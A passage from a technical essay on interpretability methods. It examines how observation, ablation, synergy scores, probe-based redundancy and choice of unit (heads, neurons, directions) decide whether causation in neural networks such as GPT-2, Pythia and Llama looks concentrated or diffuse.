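| AND pair | 1 bit | −0.19 | 0.5; 0.5; 0.5 |
| Chain (B copies A) | 1 bit | 0 | 0.5; 0.5; 0.5 |
| Main and backup | 0 | −0.19 | 0; 0; 0.5 |
| Worker and idle | 0 | 0 | 0.5; 0; 0.5 |

Observation and ablation group the networks differently. Under observation, the duplicate pair looks the same as the AND pair and the chain, although only the duplicate pair can lose a component without harming the network. The backup looks the same as the idle component. Under ablation, the duplicate pair looks the same as the main-and-backup pair, although the duplicates have a full bit of redundancy and the main and backup have none.

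Better estimates wouldn't solve this problem. In the duplicate pair, the AND pair and the chain, A, B and the output all equal x on every input, so recordings of the three networks are identical. Liardi and colleagues note that when different mechanisms produce the same probabilities, no purely statistical measure can distinguish them.

Setting the components at random shows that the idle component has no influence, but it still doesn't distinguish the OR of the duplicates from their AND. Swapping the labels yes and no turns OR into AND, and it doesn't change the distribution of the random bits.

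We can tell the backup from the idle component by zeroing A and recording B again, as with the ablation curves. B then shares 1 bit with the output in the main-and-backup network and still shares none in the worker-and-idle network.

Even in a trained network, the information in a component may have little effect on the output. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* describes a method that discards attention heads with little causal effect, then sorts the rest by the information they carry. Without the first step, the method classified the heads differently and its final performance was worse.

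### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They had models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families generate 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, on topics from grammar to empathy. At every token, they recorded the norm (length) of each attention head's output vector, which gave a time series for each head. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they recorded the experts instead of the heads.

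Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then analysed every pair of heads with integrated information decomposition, which extends PID to changes over time. It divides up the information that the two heads' norms at one token provide about their norms at the next. At each token, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. They used two of these parts, measuring redundancy as the information that is redundant at both tokens and synergy as the information that is synergistic at both. They averaged each measure over all the pairs involving a head, ranked the heads on both and subtracted one rank from the other.

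Attention heads in the middle layers had the most synergy relative to redundancy, while those in early and late layers were more redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

To test whether the ranking mattered, they ablated heads in order, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The divergence was larger than when they ablated heads in random order. They also added noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when these were the most synergistic heads and least when they were the most redundant.

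Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern using ten school mathematics questions. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the most synergistic heads first did the most damage, removing the most redundant heads first did the least, and random removal fell in between. How synergy varied across layers depended on what they measured. When they used only the norms of MLP outputs, synergy increased gradually with depth instead of peaking sharply in the middle.

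### What the norms leave out

The norm of a head's output measures only how strongly the head writes. If a head writes one vector for "Mary" and a different vector of the same length for "John", its output contains 1 bit about the name that is missing from the norm. Two heads' norms could also rise and fall together, perhaps at punctuation marks, while the heads write unrelated content. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and cannot capture everything a head encodes.

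Another limitation is that the decomposition's target is the two heads' own norms at the next token, not the model's answer. A high redundancy score therefore doesn't mean that the heads provide the same evidence for a prediction.

The rule for redundancy also affects what counts as synergy. The methods section of the synergistic-core study gives Williams and Beer's rule, but Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule. Fernando Rosas is an author of both papers. Zhang and colleagues state the minimum rule explicitly for their own version, and this rule gives a surprising result for unrelated heads. Suppose each head's norm is high or low with equal probability, and both norms keep their values at the next token.

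1. The two current norms provide 2 bits about the two next norms. This is the case of two separate bits, so the rule reports 1 bit of synergy about the next pair.
2. About either next norm alone, there is no synergy, because one current norm already determines it.
3. About what the next norms have in common, the rule again reports 1 bit of synergy. The current pair provides 1 bit about each next norm, so the minimum is 1, but neither current norm alone provides information about both.
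4. The synergy that persists is the value from step 1, minus the two values from step 2, plus the value from step 3: 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits.

| The two heads' norms | Total information | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, and keep their value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated, and each keeps its value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Change at random, but whether they match stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |

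Only the last row involves information that requires both heads, yet the unrelated heads score twice as high. (Some of the other 14 parts are negative for the unrelated heads, so the total is still 2.) A synergistic core could therefore consist of heads that combine information or of heads that act independently and steadily. The score alone can't show which is true of the middle layers, and neither can this calculation, because real norms are neither identical nor completely unrelated.

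### Layer position and substitutability

The ablation results may also be due to which layers the heads are in. Removing heads in order of synergy concentrates the damage in the middle layers, while removing them in random order spreads it over the whole model. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping a middle layer tended to disturb later layers more than skipping an outer one. A head in the middle layers might therefore matter more than average, regardless of its synergy score.

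As with ablation curves, the random heads should come from the same layers as the ranked ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used such a control for 184 heads in GPT-2-large that its analysis of the weights had grouped together. Replacing their outputs with means destroyed 108.5% of the model's gain on a task that relies on induction heads. The comparison set had the same number of heads from each layer, though ten had to come from the original group because some layers had too few others. Replacing the comparison set's outputs destroyed only 20.3% of the gain, so layer position explains little of the original result. A similar control would show how much of the synergistic core's importance comes from its layer position.

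The GPT-2-large experiment is also better evidence of redundancy than either study of norms. Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 3.6% of the gain, while removing the rest of the group but keeping those five destroyed 102%. The five heads were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain.

Ablating heads in order of synergy doesn't test whether the redundant ones can replace one another. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expect losing redundant heads to do little damage because redundancy provides robustness, but losing heads that are idle or irrelevant to mathematics would also do little damage. If the most redundant heads substituted mainly for one another, disrupting the most redundant quarter of heads at once should have been especially harmful, but it did the least harm. Their substitutes may lie outside that quarter, or the heads may not have mattered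 much for the task. Measuring the interaction between heads with high redundancy scores would test more directly whether they can replace one another.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also gave selected heads of a small mathematics model further training. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half of the heads improved the model more than training the redundant half or a random half. With supervised training, there was no significant difference. These results suggest that the ranking identifies useful heads to train, but they don't test whether heads can substitute for one another.

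### Diffused redundancy

Another way to measure shared information is to train a new classifier on part of a layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, did this with image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the layer just before the output and trained a linear probe on them to classify images from a different dataset. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of its inputs. On CIFAR-10, a probe trained on a random 20% of ResNet50's neurons in that layer came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole layer.

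They define diffused redundancy as the share of neurons that an experimenter can discard at random while keeping a chosen fraction of the full layer's performance:

DR = 1 − f/n,

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number that reaches the target on average. They estimated f with five random subsets of each size. The table uses a target of 90%. The numbers of classes are 10 for CIFAR-10, 100 for CIFAR-100, 102 for Flowers and 37 for Pets.

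| Model | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The results varied little between random subsets of neurons, so the useful information wasn't confined to a few of them. The same ResNet50 layer can do without 90% of its neurons on one task but only 20% on another, so the score depends on the task as well as the layer. The score also fell when Nanda and colleagues retrained models with narrower layers.

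Neurons can be redundant without being copies of one another. Suppose a layer represents two features, p and q, with four neurons whose values are p + q, p − q, p + 2q and 2p − q. Any two of them are enough to calculate both features, so a probe could be trained without the other two. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. Once k was large enough, k randomly chosen neurons worked about as well as the k directions in which the layer's activity varied most. Training that discouraged neurons from being correlated made surprisingly little difference.

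The score measures what a probe can decode from a layer, rather than what the network uses. A new probe is trained on each subset of neurons, so its weights can adapt to the missing ones, whereas an ablation leaves the network's own output weights fixed. In Casper and colleagues' example of a network that computes 5.5u − 4.5u, a new probe could recover u perfectly from either unit, but removing one unit without changing the weights changes the output from u to 5.5u or −4.5u. The probes also perform tasks that the network wasn't trained for, so they may rely on information that the network doesn't use for its own classifications.

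To test how much the network itself depends on these neurons, an experimenter would have to keep its original output weights, ablate random subsets of the neurons and measure accuracy on ImageNet. Diffused redundancy is better suited to deciding how much of a layer to store. For CIFAR-10 or Pets, a new classifier trained on about 205 of ResNet50's 2,048 neurons would preserve 90% of the full layer's accuracy. For Flowers, the classifier would need about 1,640.

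## When does the choice of metric decide whether causation looks diffuse?

To call causation diffuse, a researcher has to decide what counts as a component, how many components count as "many" and how large an effect counts as "large". Published studies make these choices differently, and causation in the same network can look diffuse under some choices but not others.

### From scores to a verdict

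A common approach is to count how many of the most important components must be removed together to eliminate a fixed share of the effect, say 90%. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports its Pythia-410M results in a similar form. It selects heads separately for four orderings of the evidence in the prompt, and sets of 1 to 12 heads account for between 65.5% and 91.6% of the evidence's effect on the answer. *Representations in Motion* (2026) ranks heads by the effect of patching each one alone, then patches up to 30 of them together. A handful recovers most of the effect, while equal numbers of random heads recover almost none.

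Other researchers set a threshold for the largest single effect, and call the behaviour distributed if no component reaches it. The effective number uses every score instead. If eᵢ is the single effect of component i, then

effective number = (Σ eᵢ)² / Σ eᵢ².

The effective number equals *n* when *n* components have equal effects, and 1 when one component has the whole effect. Each of the nine voters has a single effect of 2 on the margin, so their effective number is 18² / (9 × 2²) = 324/36 = 9. Each voter's single effect on the final answer is zero, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

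These statistics can disagree even when effects are additive. Suppose one component contributes 50 points to a behaviour and each of fifty others contributes 1.

| Statistic | One large, fifty small | Nine voters, margin |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single share | 50% | 11% |
| Components needed for 50% | 1 | 5 |
| Components needed for 90% | 41 | 9 |
| Effective number | 3.9 | 9 |

The network with one large component looks more concentrated than the voters in three rows and more diffuse in the other. Both would count as distributed under an 80% threshold.

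The effective number is also 0/0 for the duplicate pair. Replacing single effects with Shapley values avoids this, but gives 2 for both the duplicates and the AND pair. Negative effects cause a different problem. For GPT-2 small's three name movers, the denoising effects give an effective number of 2.4, but the noising effects (0.294, −0.473 and 0.378) give 0.09, which is meaningless as a count of heads. Taking absolute values first raises this to 2.9, but counts a head that harms the behaviour as one of its causes.

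Many papers use none of these formulas and instead judge by how the individual effects are distributed. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) measures how each of more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct affects the probability of words that the prompt forbids. Most heads had almost no effect, and a few shifted the logit by up to 4 in either direction. The paper concludes that the behaviour comes from a few specialised components and not from the whole model. These results are good evidence that some heads matter a lot, but weak evidence that the others don't. If 1,000 heads each contributed 0.01 logits and the contributions added, the total would be 10 logits. Heads that substitute for one another would also score near zero. Removing all the low-scoring heads at once would test both possibilities.

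*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) attributes most of an effect to four components, which it ranks by the average of their noising and denoising scores. Three of them score about 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24, and the top one scores higher, so the four scores add up to more than 1.1. If a score of 1 means the whole effect, these scores can't be separate shares of it. The average would also give a duplicate and a member of the AND pair the same score, 0.5, although their separate noising and denoising scores differ. Two of the four components are entire attention layers, each with many heads.

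### Five induction heads or thirty

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* tests how much of a model's ability to copy repeated text depends on its best induction heads. Each prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The score, called the induction gain, is the average loss on the first 128 tokens minus the average loss on the copy. A model can't predict random tokens, so any gain must come from copying.

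The study selects the five heads that attend most strongly to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Separately, it uses only the weights to group heads into communities, based on how well the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. It then replaces the outputs of three sets of heads with their means: those five heads, the rest of the community where they are concentrated, and the whole community. The table shows the share of the induction gain that each ablation removes. The random heads in the table come from outside the community and match it in number.

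| Model | Heads in community | Five best | Rest of community | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

(In the Pythia models, one or two of the five best heads lie outside the community.)

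Removing only the five best heads would suggest that copying is concentrated in GPT-2 small and that the same kind of head hardly matters in GPT-2 medium. Removing the whole community gives nearly the same result in both models. Tracing copying to one community is a strong finding in GPT-2 small, where the community contains about a fifth of the heads. It is a weaker finding in Pythia-2.8B, where the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads (43%).

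The percentages are not shares of a fixed total. In GPT-2 small, the five best heads and the other 25 destroy 60.8% and 72.9%, which add up to 133.7%, although removing all thirty destroys only 94.7%. By this division, the two groups have overlapping effects. The study also divides the community into three parts, and the comparison then reverses:

1. The five best heads destroy 60.8% of the gain.
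2. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, destroys 1.9%.
3. The other 24 heads destroy 13.5%.
4. These add up to 76.2%, which is less than the 94.7% from removing everything.

The study cites this excess as a sign of redundancy. The excess comes from inside the group of 25, where head 4.11 and the other 24 destroy 15.4% when removed separately but 72.9% together. A plausible explanation is that some of the 24 can supply the previous-token information that 4.11 normally supplies. The induction heads need that information, so they and the group of 25 would form a chain, and removing either stage would break it. Both kinds of interaction can then exist in one community, and the way the experimenter divides it determines which one shows. (The 13.5% is itself uncertain, since one random set of 24 heads from the same layers destroyed 36.1%.)

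### An 80% rule and a four-part route

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran the same search on two similar tasks and got opposite results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has two visible bits, which depend only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The tasks, Q8 and D8, are named after the mathematical groups that define them and differ only in how a move updates the hidden bit.

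Shih and colleagues changed the model's internal value for the hidden bit without changing the token it had written. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Their score is how much more often the model follows the edited state than the original one. To find how the edit takes effect, they ablated 38 candidate routes one at a time. Most were attention edges, which carry information from one token to another within a layer.

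Under a rule set before scoring, a single component counted as responsible only if removing it eliminated at least 80% of the score. It also had to pass checks with a control edge and with restoration. In Q8, removing an edge in layer 22 eliminated 94% of the score, and removing the next-best candidate eliminated 15%. In D8, the same edge had the largest effect, but removing it eliminated only 24%.

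The D8 search would have failed under the 80% rule alone. Shih and colleagues instead chose four edges, fixed the set and tested it on eight new samples. Removing all four eliminated 68.4% of the score on average, while removing the control edges had little effect. They had set a lower standard for joint routes, with 70% or more counting as strong and 40–70% as partial, so they call this route partial. They describe all these cutoffs as conventions. Any single-component threshold between 25% and 94% would give the same contrast between the tasks. The label "partial" is more sensitive to the choice of cutoff, because the confidence interval over all ten samples, 66.9% to 70.4%, includes 70%.

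The table shows how much removing each D8 edge lowers the score, first alone and then with the other three already removed. Removing all four lowers the score by 0.532.

| Edge | Removed alone | Removed after the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| Effective number | 3.2 | 2.3 |

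The layer-23 edge has the smallest effect when removed alone, but once the others are gone, removing it has a larger effect than removing any single edge from the intact network. In one sample, removing the edges one after another eliminated a total of 24%, 30%, 33% and then 68% of the score, with the layer-23 edge removed last. An experimenter who stopped after three edges would have reported about half the effect. The effective number, calculated here from the table, also depends on whether the other edges are present, suggesting about three equal contributors in the intact network and about two in the damaged one.

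Four edges may not be the best count either. The chosen route did more damage than about 99.6% of random sets of four edges, but at least one random set did nearly twice as much. Shih and colleagues didn't establish whether that set would pass the same checks. They also searched for routes in only one model family, so it is unclear whether the difference between Q8 and D8 comes from the tasks or from how this particular model learned them.

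### Many copies or one distributed code

When removing any single unit has no effect but removing all of them has a large one, the units may be copies of one computation, or they may form a distributed code, a pattern across many units that no single unit reproduces. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found both cases in the same network.

The model has 125 million parameters and 12 layers, and its MLP units compute simple logical operations. An intersection unit multiplies two values between 0 and 1, so its output is high only if both are high. The median change in loss from zeroing one of these units was about zero, but zeroing all of them raised the loss by 0.65 nats.

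To find out which explanation was right, Oskin used a test based on rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build up a set of outputs:

1. Record what a layer's intersection units together write to the residual stream at each token.
2. Remove that contribution.
3. Add back an approximation of it made from only *r* independent patterns.
4. Increase *r* until the loss recovers.

In layer 0, four patterns restored 95% of the effect, with about 180 units for each pattern. A single unit could reproduce each pattern with a correlation above 0.9. In layers 9 and 10, recovery took about 256 patterns. Each drew on 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7. Ablating single units gave results near zero at both depths.

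Rank doesn't settle the question alone. The next table shows three ways in which four units could carry information.

| Arrangement | Rank | Best correlation of one unit with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one signal | 1 | 1 |
| Four independent signals, one per unit | 4 | 1 |
| Four independent signals, each spread equally over all four units | 4 | 0.5 |

A high rank could mean many separate features with one unit each, so the evidence for a distributed code is the low correlations in layers 9 and 10. A low rank doesn't show that one copy is enough. The nine voters carry the same signal, so their contribution has rank 1. But adding back that one pattern restores the combined strength of all nine votes, while a single vote with the other eight set to zero would lose. The units in layer 0 could be duplicates, each sufficient alone, or weak contributors that carry the same signal.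 Keeping one unit per pattern at its normal strength and removing the rest would distinguish these cases.

The test also showed a problem with ranking patterns by variance. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74–90% of the variance in the intersection units' activity, but in layer 10, restoring that pattern alone recovered only 3.7% of the loss. Measured by variance, this layer would look highly concentrated, even though the part that affects predictions was spread over hundreds of smaller patterns.

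Even in layer 10, the best single unit detected line breaks perfectly and detected digits slightly better than a weighted combination of all the units did. The distributed patterns concerned more abstract features, such as clause boundaries, which involved 21 units. These results come from one training run of an unusual architecture. Oskin considers it plausible that ordinary transformers have the same structure, but didn't run the rank test on one.

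### The choice of unit

Every count depends on how the experimenter divides the network. If four neurons each add 1 to a logit by writing along the same direction, the effective number of components is 4 when counting neurons, but 1 when counting directions or whole MLP blocks. The same is true on a larger scale of GPT-2 small's copying ability. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ablated heads and neurons, and also deleted two directions from the residual stream before every layer.

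| Removed from GPT-2 small | Share of all such units | Induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 best induction heads | 3.5% | 60.8% |
| 30 heads in the community | 21% | 94.7% |
| 100 neurons | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 neurons | 2.7% | 19.5% |
| 2 directions | 0.3% | 92.3% |

Copying looks diffuse in neurons, moderately concentrated in heads and extremely concentrated in directions. But the rows aren't equally good tests. The study chose neurons by how strongly their outputs align with what the induction heads read, so deleting a different 1,000 neurons might do more damage. Deleting a direction also interferes with every component that uses it, which is one reason two directions can matter so much. Deleting those two raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, compared with 0.5 for removing the thirty heads. Deleting two random directions destroyed only 0.2% of the gain, so these two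 are special, but they are a channel that components share, not a pair of parts that do the copying.

The size of a circuit can change a hundredfold between two descriptions of the same MLP block. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They counted the activations of the block's neurons instead of the numbers in its output vector, which earlier comparisons had used, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. The activations come one step before the output, and each neuron writes to thousands of output numbers, so the effect of a single neuron appears in the output as thousands of small effects.

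The method of ranking neurons mattered too. With a common gradient-based method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. With a newer method, about 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the behaviour, and removing them almost eliminated it. The belief that neurons are too diffuse a unit for finding circuits was therefore at least partly a result of where and how researchers had counted. (Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so even "200 neurons" depends on a convention.)

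Heads can also be too small a unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces that add up to the original. In attention layers, the pieces had specific roles but typically spanned several heads. Such a role would look distributed if we counted heads but concentrated if we counted pieces. The method favours low counts because it trains the pieces so that as few as possible matter on any input. It limits this bias by also requiring the model to work when an adversary chooses which of the supposedly unimportant pieces to ablate.

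Information can also be more or less concentrated in storage than in use. In the D8 task, the hidden bit occupied only two directions out of 3,584, but the route that updated it involved at least four edges. Shih and colleagues define edges by layer and token, not by head, so one edge may include contributions from several heads.

### Is diffuseness a fact about the network?

Some evidence suggests that diffuseness is a real property of a network. Under one procedure, the strongest edge eliminated 94% of the score in Q8 and 24% in D8, and the Q8 result held up in a second sample. A difference that large needs to be explained by the trained weights. Some units are also more natural to count as parts than others. Arora and colleagues point out that a transformer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, while no comparable operation distinguishes the individual numbers in an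 MLP block's output. If a researcher counts those output numbers and finds thousands of causes, the count therefore reflects the coordinates more than the computation.

But no unit suits every behaviour, and researchers who fix the unit must still choose the output and the intervention. Oskin traced which components contributed to predicting "than" after "The cat is much bigger". In a version of the model trained to keep its units uncorrelated, the effective number of contributors was about 15. When the same model predicted "not" or "be" after "They will never", the contributions spread over hundreds of components. Causation in a single network can therefore be concentrated for one word and diffuse for another. The replacement value can also change whether causation looks diffuse, as it did for the voters, and so can the choice between logits and probabilities.

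Oskin's uncorrelated model is a hard case for both views. Training it with a penalty on correlations between units changed its wiring without reducing its performance on the tests used. Changing a concept required editing a median of 562 units in the original model, but only one in the uncorrelated model. This is a real difference between two networks of the same design, so diffuseness can't be only a matter of description. But each unit's input also had about 15 ingredients instead of 2. The penalty therefore made causation more concentrated if we count the units that carry a concept, but more diffuse if we count the inputs that produce it.

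The relative view therefore fits the evidence better, as long as "relative" doesn't mean "arbitrary". It is a fact about the network that no single one of these 38 candidates eliminates more than 24% of the score. The claim that the update is diffuse is also factual, but only once the researcher states the unit, the output measure and the intervention.
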